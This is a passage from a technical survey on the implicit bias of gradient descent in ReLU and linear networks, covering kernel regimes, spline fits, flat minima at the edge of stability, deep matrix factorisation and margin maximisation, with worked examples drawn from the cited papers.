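Training both layers can also behave like a kernel method if the initial weights are large. Suppose a neuron's output at some input is the product vw and has to increase by 1. Both weights need to grow by only 0.5% if v = w = 10, but tenfold if v = w = 0.1. With large weights, the hinges hardly move before the network fits the data, and the output is nearly linear in the small changes to the weights. Training then amounts to a kernel method with the tangent kernel. Parhi defines this kernel as the dot product of the output's gradients at two inputs, taken with respect to the weights. This is often called the lazy or kernel regime.

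With logistic loss, the network eventually leaves the tangent-kernel regime because its weights keep growing. In one of Chizat and Bach's experiments, where the initial weights had a standard deviation of 40, the network first approached the max-margin classifier for the tangent kernel, and much later the one for the variation norm. With squared loss, training stops at an exact fit, so the effect of the initial scale is permanent.

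The relative scale of the two layers matters as well. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w (bias included) and outgoing weight v, gradient flow keeps

v² − ‖w‖²

constant, because scaling v and scaling w have the same effect on the function and hence on the loss. Neurons that start near zero therefore remain nearly balanced, as weight decay would require. If w starts much larger than v, the outgoing weights do most of the changing, and training again resembles a kernel method.

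### Smooth and piecewise linear fits

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, worked out this difference for networks with one input. When only the outgoing weights change, starting from near zero, the limit for infinite width is the exact fit that minimises

∫ |f″(x)|²/ν(x) dx,

where ν(x) is the density of hinges at x, weighted by the size of their incoming weights. If the hinges are spread uniformly, the solution is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The variation norm contains ∫|f″| instead, without the square.

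For the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the least ∫|f″| belongs uniquely to 1 − |x|, as the dual certificate showed. The cubic spline with zero second derivative at the outer points is 1 − 1.5x² + 0.5|x|³ between them:

| | cubic spline | 1 − \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| value at x = ½ | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ∫\|f″\| | 3 | 2 |
| ∫\|f″\|² | 6 | infinite |

When the outgoing weights start much larger than the incoming ones, the hinges move and tend to gather at data points. A data point attracts hinges if its error is large and has the opposite sign to a weighted average of its neighbours' errors. The fit then approaches straight lines between the data points, which have the smallest possible ∫|f″| of any function through those points. However, the analysis only explains where hinges gather, and doesn't prove that the final function has the smallest norm.

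Williams and colleagues fitted ten points from a square wave by training only the outgoing weights, and the fit approached a cubic spline as the width grew. On a sinusoid, the fit changed from smooth to piecewise linear as they increased v² − ‖w‖². *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) likewise reports a cubic smoothing spline when the first layer started with very large weights, and nearly straight lines between data points at an intermediate scale.

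### Squared loss on orthogonal inputs

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, proved that small initial weights can lead to the least-norm fit for squared loss. They assume that the inputs are orthogonal, so there are at most as many data points as input dimensions, and that the initial neurons are balanced, with random directions and signs. Unlike Chizat and Bach, they prove convergence. If the initial scale is small enough, gradient flow reaches zero loss, and as the scale tends to zero, the final weights approach an exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The resulting function also has the smallest variation norm among exact fits.

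Take three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ of length 1 with labels 3, 4 and −2. The least-norm fit is

f(x) = ((3x₁ + 4x₂)·x)₊ − (2x₃·x)₊.

One neuron can fit both positive labels with norm √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas separate neurons would have a total norm of 3 + 4 = 7. Fitting the negative label adds 2 to the single neuron's 5, so the whole network has norm 7. The linear function (3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2x₃)·x also fits the data, but its norm as a ReLU network is 2√29, or about 10.8.

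Training finds this function in stages. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so the labels alone determine the gradient. Neurons that are active at both positive examples and have positive outgoing weights turn towards 3x₁ + 4x₂, and neurons that are active at the negative example and have negative outgoing weights turn towards x₃. They grow noticeably only after turning. The positive group grows 2.5 times as fast, because growth rates are proportional to the lengths 5 and 2. It fits its labels first, and training then pauses near a saddle point until the negative group has grown.

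Boursier and colleagues observed these stages with 60 neurons and the points (−0.5, −1) and (2, 1), which become orthogonal inputs when a coordinate equal to 1 is added for the bias. Training left the first saddle point after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000. The limiting function for these data is

f(x) = (2x + 1)₊/5 − (1 − x/2)₊/1.25,

which has a kink at each data point. Its norm, with biases included, is about 1.34, while the straight line through the two points has norm at least 1.6. A preference for small norms therefore does not always lead to the straight line.

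The theorem requires at least one neuron that has a positive outgoing weight and is initially on at every positive example, and at least one that has a negative outgoing weight and is initially on at every negative example. A random neuron satisfies the first condition with probability 1/2,048 when there are ten positive examples, and about one in two million when there are twenty. The required width therefore grows exponentially with the number of data points. In narrower networks, Boursier and colleagues expect that training will still reach zero loss, but that the learned function will have more kinks and a larger norm.

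### When small initial weights do not give the least norm

Boursier and colleagues conjectured that the least-norm result holds beyond orthogonal inputs. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić found a counterexample in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023). In their setting, a single ReLU "teacher" neuron generates the labels, and every input is within 45° of the teacher's weight vector. Under mild conditions, gradient flow reaches zero loss, and the network approaches the teacher as the initial scale tends to zero. In this limit, all the network's active neurons point in the same direction, so its weights have the lowest possible rank. But on some data sets, a rank-2 network fits the data with a smaller weight norm.

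For example, give the inputs (−0.6, 0.6), (0, 0.65) and (0.5, 0.6) the label 1. With a bias coordinate, the teacher is the neuron that always outputs 1, and its norm is 1 when biases count. The function

0.703(0.65x₂ + 1)₊ + 0.038(−x₁)₊ + 0.046(x₁)₊

fits the data up to rounding with a norm of only about 0.92. It uses one neuron that nearly fits all three points and two small ones that correct the errors. Gradient flow does not find it, because all the useful neurons turn in the same direction early on and stay together.

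The same early alignment can prevent the network from fitting the data exactly. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved this in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* for a family of three-point data sets, such as (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1). Two neurons can fit these points exactly with a V-shaped function. But gradient flow from small initial weights converges to the best straight-line fit, which predicts 0.7 at all three inputs, however wide the network is.

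Neurons that have positive outgoing weights and are on at one or more data points first turn until they are on at all three. They then behave like a single neuron and grow until they reach the best linear fit. A positive neuron that is on only at x = 0.9 could reduce the remaining errors, but none is left. A negative neuron could help only by lowering the prediction at x = 0, but if it is on there, it is also on at one of the outer points, where the prediction is already too low, so overall it would increase the loss.

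The three-point result does not contradict the theorem in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* that gradient flow on an infinitely wide network reaches a global minimum if it converges. That theorem requires a smooth activation function, which ensures that the neurons continue to cover all directions throughout training, whereas ReLU neurons can leave some directions completely uncovered. The same paper also reports experiments in which ReLU networks learned from a teacher with four neurons. With 100 or 1,000 neurons the network recovered the teacher, but with five it could get stuck. These experiments do not conflict with the three-point result either, because they used new random examples at each step.

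No simple replacement for the variation norm covers all these cases. Chistikov and colleagues cite Vardi and Shamir's result that no nontrivial penalty on the weights exactly describes what gradient flow selects under squared loss, even for a single ReLU neuron.

### Large steps and flat minima

The step size η imposes a different kind of constraint by limiting which minima gradient descent can settle at. On the quadratic loss ½hθ², each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, a curvature of h = 15 gives a factor of −0.5, so θ approaches the minimum at zero, but h = 25 gives a factor of −1.5, so θ moves away. Likewise, with many weights, gradient descent can settle only at minima where the largest curvature in any direction is at most 2/η. These minima are called stable. During training, the largest curvature often rises to about 2/η and stays there, which is known as the edge of stability.

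For a network with one input, stability limits the kinks of the function. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) credits the original result to Mulayoff and colleagues. The derivation below assumes that the network fits the data exactly and has an output bias, and that the loss is half the mean squared error.

At an exact fit, the curvature of the loss along a unit vector u is the average of (∇f(xᵢ)·u)² over the data, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so taking u along the average gradient shows that the largest curvature h is at least the squared length of the average gradient.

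Now consider a neuron v(wx − b)₊ with w > 0 and hinge t = b/w. Let p be the fraction of the data to the right of t, s the average distance of those points from t, and m the average of their positions. The average gradient has entries wps for v, vpm for w and −vp for b. The output bias contributes an entry of 1. Summing the squares gives

h ≥ 1 + Σₖ [(wps)² + v²p²(1 + m²)] ≥ 1 + 2 Σₖ |v||w| p²s√(1 + m²),

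where v, w, p, s and m belong to neuron k. The last step uses a² + b² ≥ 2ab. Let ω(t) be the smaller of p²s√(1 + m²) and the corresponding value for a left-facing neuron. Since h ≤ 2/η at a stable minimum,

∫ |f″(x)| ω(x) dx ≤ (h − 1)/2 ≤ 1/η − ½.

The left side is the integral ∫|f″| from the one-dimensional case, with a weight that depends on the data. The bound holds however the function is distributed over the neurons, so rescaling the weights cannot avoid it. For η > 2 the right side is negative, so no exact fit is stable. If the fit is not exact and the inputs lie in [−1, 1], Liang and colleagues' version adds 2√(2 · loss) to the right side.

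For data spread evenly over [−1, 1] and η = 0.1, the bound on the integral is 9.5. It allows a single kink of the following size:

| position of the kink | weight ω | largest possible kink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | about 55,000 |

Stability limits kinks in the middle of the data much more than kinks near the edge, because a kink near the edge affects few data points and so adds little to the curvature of the loss. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises a kink of a given size at least as much at the edge as in the middle.

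### Flat minima in many dimensions

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extended the bound to several inputs, again for exact fits, and found that it was tight on MNIST. Liang and colleagues removed the requirement of an exact fit. In their version, the weight multiplies the mass of each hinge in the Radon description of the variation norm. For inputs spread evenly over the unit ball, it behaves like

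(1 − |t|)^(d+2)

for a hinge at distance |t| from the centre. A neuron that rises from zero at distance 0.8 to 1 at the boundary has coefficient 5 in every dimension. With this weight, it counts 0.04 for d = 1 but only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for d = 10. A high-dimensional ball also has room for exponentially many such neurons that are never on at the same input. A function can therefore have a great many tall bumps near the boundary and still have a small weighted norm.

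Liang and colleagues use these bumps to show that functions with a small weighted norm are hard to learn. No method can guarantee a mean squared error that falls faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for d > 1, or n^(−1/2) for d = 1. They also prove that stable minima attain at least the rate

n^(−(d+3)/(2d² + 6d + 3)),

up to logarithmic factors, if the network fits every noisy label at least as closely as the true function does. This upper bound measures the error at the training inputs. The table compares the exponents with the one for weight decay from the previous section:

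| d | bounded weighted norm, at best | stable minima, proved | weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.51 |

For d = 10, halving the error takes at least 45 times as much data with the weighted norm, even at the best possible rate, compared with 3.4 times for weight decay. For d = 1, Qiao and colleagues had earlier obtained the exponent 0.8 for stable minima too, but they measured the error only on an interval strictly inside the data, which excludes the edge, where the slower rates arise.

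The rates in the table apply to two different sets of functions. Weight decay has the better rate for functions with a small ordinary variation norm. The lower bound for the weighted norm comes from functions outside that set, so it does not prove that stable minima learn simple functions slowly. For the stable minima themselves, the largest gap between training and test error cannot in general shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). This gap does tend to zero, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)) up to logarithms, so stability provides some protection against overfitting.

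Liang and colleagues trained networks on 32 to 512 examples of a linear function with noise of variance 1, in dimension d = 1 to 5. Without weight decay and with step size 0.2, the measured exponent fell to about 0.1 at d = 5. With weight decay and step size 0.01, it stayed above 0.5.

In ten dimensions, Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with step size 0.9. The largest curvature oscillated around 2/0.9 ≈ 2.2, as expected at the edge of stability. Each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples but kept large weights, a pattern they call "neural shattering". The mean squared error was about 1.105, close to the variance of the noise, compared with 0.055 for a run with weight decay and step size 0.01. The two runs differed in both step size and weight decay, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of large steps, but it does show that a flat minimum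 can fit noise even when the target is linear.

The theory assumes that the data fill a ball evenly, and data with another shape would give a different weight. It also covers only one hidden layer. Nacson and colleagues prove that one-hidden-layer networks at stable minima can approximate every sufficiently smooth function, but that there is another function they cannot approximate well unless the step size tends to zero. A network with two hidden layers can represent that function at a stable minimum.

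## Which functions gradient descent selects in deeper networks

No known norm describes in general which function gradient descent selects in networks with more than one hidden layer. In linear networks with squared loss, training can make every norm of the function grow without bound while the error falls. In classification, ReLU networks approach a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that separate the classes, but better solutions may exist arbitrarily close to it. As with one hidden layer, most of these results concern gradient flow.

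### Completing a matrix

Much of the evidence comes from matrix completion, where some entries of a matrix W are known and the task is to fill in the rest. One can write W as a product W_L⋯W₁ and run gradient descent on the squared error at the known entries. This trains a linear network of depth L, and the other entries of W are its predictions. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the network can represent every matrix, so infinitely many solutions fit the known entries exactly.

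Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied the case W = UUᵀ, a network of depth 2 whose second layer is the transpose of its first. In one experiment, they took 300 random measurements of a rank-2 symmetric 50 × 50 matrix; a symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries. With small steps and small initial weights, gradient descent recovered the matrix well, although U was also 50 × 50 and the training loss had no penalty. They conjectured that as the initial weights tend to zero, gradient flow converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm is the weight-decay penalty for L = 2, so if the conjecture holds, training without weight decay would find the same fit as explicitly minimising the size of the weights.

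They proved the conjecture for the case where the measurement matrices commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ). Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of W, with the weights in a matrix Aᵢ. If these matrices commute and training starts from a multiple of the identity, gradient flow changes only the eigenvalues of W. Suppose that W has eigenvalues a and b, and the only measurement is 2a + b = 2. Both eigenvalues start at α and grow exponentially, but a grows twice as fast, so a/α = (b/α)². For α = 0.0001, training ends at a ≈ 0.995 and b ≈ 0.01. As α tends to zero, the result approaches a = 1 and b = 0, which has nuclear norm 1, compared with 2 for the alternative a = 0 and b = 2.

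### What depth changes

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended the theorem for commuting measurements to every depth and showed that the limit still has the smallest nuclear norm. In this setting, training a deeper network therefore does not minimise the weight-decay cost of the same depth, the sum of the singular values each raised to the power 2/L, although one might expect it to.

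A 2 × 2 matrix shows the difference. Suppose both diagonal entries must equal 1 and the other two are unknown. If training starts from a small multiple of the identity, the matrix stays diagonal, so training ends at the identity. The matrix of four ones also fits. Its singular values are 2 and 0, while those of the identity are 1 and 1, so both matrices have nuclear norm 2. But at L = 4, the weight-decay cost is 2 for the identity and only √2 for the matrix of ones. The identity is not even a local minimum of this cost, because setting both unknown entries to a small ε changes the singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and √(1 + ε) + √(1 − ε) is less than 2.

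This theorem depends on a special starting point and on commuting measurements. Arora and colleagues also trained networks from small random weights to complete 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. When many entries were known, networks of every depth found the true matrix, which was also the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, so a preference for small nuclear norm would give the same result as one for low rank. With fewer known entries, the trained networks had a larger nuclear norm than the minimum-norm fit but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank that gives little weight to small singular values. The effect was stronger at L = 3 than at L = 2, and the deeper networks recovered the true matrix more accurately.

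The reason lies in how fast singular values grow. Arora and colleagues assume that the layers are balanced, which is approximately true for small initial weights. The speed of a singular value σ is then the slope of the loss in its direction multiplied by

L · σ^(2 − 2/L).

If the slopes are equal, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 at L = 2, about 460 times as fast at L = 3 and 1,000 times as fast at L = 4. Large singular values can therefore fit the data before small ones grow noticeably. Because the theorem and the experiments supported different conclusions, Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm or quasi-norm describes the outcome.

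### An entry that grows without bound

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proved a stronger statement with a 2 × 2 matrix. The off-diagonal entries should equal 1, the bottom right entry should be 0, and the top left entry w is unknown. As training reduces the loss, w can grow without bound.

The proof relies on the determinant keeping its sign. By the growth law above, a small singular value changes at a rate at most proportional to its size, because the exponent 2 − 2/L is at least 1. It therefore cannot reach zero in finite time, so the determinant cannot change sign. Let z be the current value of the bottom right entry. Once the two entries with target 1 are close to 1, the determinant is about wz − 1. If the determinant started positive, wz must stay above about 1. When z has fallen to 0.01, w must be at least about 100,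 and when z has fallen to 0.0001, w must be at least about 10,000.

With ℓ as half the sum of squared errors, Razin and Cohen prove that every norm of W is at least

a/√ℓ − b,

where a and b depend on the norm. The distance from W to the nearest matrix of rank 1 is at most 3√(2ℓ). As the loss tends to zero, every norm therefore tends to infinity while the matrix approaches rank 1.

The theorem holds for every depth L ≥ 2 if the hidden layers have at least two neurons. It assumes gradient flow, balanced layers and a positive determinant at the start. The last condition holds with probability ½ for the usual random initial weights, however small they are, because flipping the sign of one row flips the sign of the determinant. The bounds apply at every moment of training, but they imply divergence only if the loss tends to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss tends to zero for L = 2 when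 the initial matrix is α times the identity, with α between 0 and 1.

The effect also occurs when the target is close to 0 but not exactly 0. If the bottom right entry should equal 0.01, every exact fit with a positive determinant has w > 100, although fits with w = 0 exist. Norms then stay finite, but moving the target closer to zero can make any given norm exceed its minimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

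As predicted, the unknown entry grew as the loss fell in Razin and Cohen's experiments with ordinary gradient descent when the initial determinant was positive. All runs followed the same curve at first, but later left it as the growth weakened. Greater depth, smaller steps and smaller initial weights all strengthened the effect, with the largest change between L = 2 and L = 3.

They also filled in missing entries of three- and four-dimensional arrays, with length 8 in each dimension, by training a sum of products of vectors. This model corresponds to a nonlinear network that multiplies numbers where a ReLU network would apply its activation function. An array's rank is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. Gradient descent again tended to find arrays of low rank, though they have no theorem for this case.

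The conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues assumes that training converges to a finite matrix, so the 2 × 2 example does not formally refute it. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a 4 × 4 example that does. Six entries are known, each equal to 1 or 100. Gradient flow from infinitesimal weights converges to the rank-1 matrix uuᵀ with u = (1, 100, 1, 100), whose nuclear norm is 20,002. A rank-2 matrix fits the same entries with nuclear norm 400. The known entries are chosen so that every rank-1 matrix at which training can stop already fits them, and the rank never has to increase.

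### Why a nonconvex penalty does not explain this

Ongie and Parhi connect these findings to their result that the weight-decay cost of deep networks is not a norm. They write that this cost's nonconvexity justifies Razin and Cohen's "empirical observations" that norms may not explain what deep networks learn. But Razin and Cohen's main result is a theorem, and it covers quasi-norms as well as norms, so replacing a norm with a nonconvex quasi-norm does not avoid it.

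One can check this directly. Every exact fit of the 2 × 2 example has determinant −1, so its singular values are σ and 1/σ for some σ ≥ 1. Its weight-decay cost at depth L is

σ^(2/L) + σ^(−2/L),

which is smallest for σ = 1, where w = 0:

| w | singular values | effective rank | cost, L = 2 | cost, L = 4 | cost, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 1.06 | 10.2 | 3.49 | 2.22 |
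| 100 | 100 and 0.01 | 1.001 | 100 | 10.1 | 2.91 |

At every finite depth L, minimising the weight-decay cost gives w = 0, while gradient flow from a positive determinant sends w to infinity. The differences in cost between exact fits shrink as L grows, but the fits stay in the same order. The exact fits also all have rank 2, so rank does not distinguish them. Of these three quantities, only the distance to the nearest rank-1 matrix falls during training.

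The same conclusion applies to the quasi-norm for ReLU networks, because restricting it to linear functions gives a quasi-norm on matrices, and Razin and Cohen's theorem covers those. This doesn't affect Ongie and Parhi's theorems, which concern an explicit penalty.

Even with weight decay, gradient flow may not reach the global minimum of the training problem. In the 2 × 2 example with a small penalty, the global minimum lies near w = 0 and has a negative determinant. Weight decay shrinks each singular value in proportion to its size, so gradient flow from balanced layers still cannot change the sign of the determinant. If the determinant starts positive, the penalty keeps w finite, but training never reaches that minimum.

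Results about networks trained with weight decay therefore depend on assumptions about training. Ongie and Parhi's width theorem and Jacot's low-rank results assume that training reaches a global minimum. Ongie and Parhi also cite 2026 work by Huang and colleagues on learning compositions of functions that each depend on few variables. The error bounds in that work assume that the weights satisfy a norm constraint.

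### Classification and stationary points

More is known about classification with logistic loss. Consider a ReLU network without biases, so that multiplying all its weights θ by c > 0 multiplies its output by cᴸ. Such a network is called homogeneous. As with one hidden layer, only the direction of θ can converge once the network classifies every data point correctly. A natural candidate for the limit is the solution of

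minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf_θ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every data point,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared weights. A global solution has the smallest weight-decay cost among all networks of this architecture with a margin of at least 1.

Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that gradient flow approaches stationary points of this problem. They showed that a smoothed version of the normalised margin, which is the smallest yᵢf_θ(xᵢ) divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, never decreases once the loss is low enough. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction of the weights converges.

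At a stationary point, the weights satisfy

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ∇f_θ(xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and λᵢ can be positive only if yᵢf_θ(xᵢ) = 1. This is plausible as a limit of training, because each point adds a multiple of yᵢ∇f_θ(xᵢ) to the weights, and the points with the smallest margin eventually dominate the sum.

The theorem holds for networks of finite width, but it assumes that at some point in training the network classifies all the data correctly with a sufficiently small loss. For logistic loss, a total below ln 2 is enough. The ReLU result also requires infinitely small steps, while the version for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth activation function.

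Convergence is slow. The length of the weight vector grows like (ln t)^(1/L), so at L = 4 it increases by only about 19% between time 1,000 and time 1,000,000. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). The normalised margin reached about 0.00018 with a fixed learning rate and about 0.0012 when they increased the learning rate as the loss fell.

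Lyu and Li cite a proof by Wei and colleagues that, with weight decay, the global minima approach the direction of largest margin as the penalty weight tends to zero. Without a penalty, gradient flow reaches only a stationary point, which may have a smaller margin.

### A stationary point that is not a local optimum

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that these stationary points are global optima for fully connected linear networks of any depth with one output. In ReLU networks, they may not even be local optima, even with just one hidden layer.

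An example of this kind has two neurons and the data points (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. Suppose that the first neuron points upwards and is on at both points, while the second points downwards and is off at both. The second neuron never receives a gradient, so its weights stay constant while the first neuron grows. Up to scaling, the limit is

4(x₂)₊,

which equals 1 at both points. With balanced weights, its cost ½‖θ‖² is 4. The function (x₁)₊ + (−x₁)₊ also equals 1 at both points, but costs only 2.

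One can improve on the limit without going that far. The function

(0.1x₁ + 3.6x₂)₊ + 0.2(−x₁)₊

still equals 1 at both points and costs about 3.80. Arbitrarily small changes of the same form also lower the cost, so the limit is not a local optimum. The first neuron turns slightly towards one point, and the second neuron, whose share of the total weight had vanished, makes up the difference at the other. Gradient flow cannot make this change, because the second neuron is off at both points.

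Vardi and colleagues prove that, for some data sets, random initial weights lead to such failures with a probability bounded away from zero. This is consistent with Chizat and Bach's result for one hidden layer, which assumes infinitely many neurons that initially cover all directions.

The second neuron in the example has zero input at both points in the normalised limit. Vardi and colleagues therefore ask what happens if every hidden neuron has a nonzero input at every data point:

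| network | stationary point in general | if no neuron has zero input at a data point |
|---|---|---|
| linear, fully connected, any L | global optimum | global optimum |
| linear, some connections missing, L = 2 | may not be a local optimum | global optimum |
| ReLU, L = 2 | may not be a local optimum | local optimum, may not be global |
| linear or ReLU, some connections missing, L > 2 | may not be a local optimum | may not be a local optimum |

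The positive results for L = 2 also require that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. For deeper networks, Vardi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the stationary point is optimal when one layer varies and the others stay fixed. The optimum is global for linear networks and, under the condition on neuron inputs, local for ReLU networks. Changing several layers at once could still give an improvement.

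Most of their counterexamples use specific initial weights, and for those cases they do not establish how likely failure is from random initial weights.

### A single neuron with squared loss

The margin problem has no general counterpart for squared loss. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) proved this even for a single neuron (w·x)₊ trained by gradient flow from w = 0. If a penalty on w is smallest, among exact fits, at the trained weights for every data set that training fits exactly, it must have the same value for all nonzero w, so it cannot describe which exact fit gradient flow finds.

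Their example has three inputs and three data points:

(3, −1, 0) ↦ 16, (4, 2, 0) ↦ 18, (0, γ, γ) ↦ 0,

where γ ≥ 0 varies. For every γ, the weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit the data exactly, and s = 0 gives the shortest vector. But the value of s that gradient flow reaches depends on γ:

| γ | final value of s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

Fitting the first two points initially increases w₂, so for γ > 0 the neuron is on at the third point, where it should output zero. Correcting this error lowers w₃. Later w₂ falls towards −1 and the neuron switches off at the third point. The error there is then zero and w₃ stops changing, so the final weights depend on the path that training took.

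A penalty that explained all these outcomes would have to take the same value at all four values of s. Rotating the inputs and rescaling the labels extends this to other directions and lengths, and together these equalities make the penalty constant away from zero. The difficulty arises because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. With a strictly increasing activation function, gradient flow that reaches an exact fit always converges to the one closest to the starting point.

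Vardi and Shamir prove that the distance from w to any exact fit never increases during training. So if training starts at zero and reaches an exact fit, the weight vector it finds is still at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits exactly. In the example with γ = 5, it is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest. Razin and Cohen's matrix example has no such bound, because every norm tends to infinity even though exact fits of finite norm exist.

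For a network with one hidden neuron, v(w·x)₊, Vardi and Shamir show that a penalty can express only the balance between v and ‖w‖ that gradient flow from near zero maintains. Their proof relies on an assumption about the limit of training, which they support with simulations. A penalty valid for all ReLU networks with one hidden layer would also have to apply to a network with a single neuron, so it cannot favour small norms among balanced weights.

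Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for approximate penalties or ones that also depend on the data. A data-dependent penalty would explain something only if it depended on the data in a simple way. Otherwise one could set it to 0 at the weights that training finds and to 1 everywhere else.
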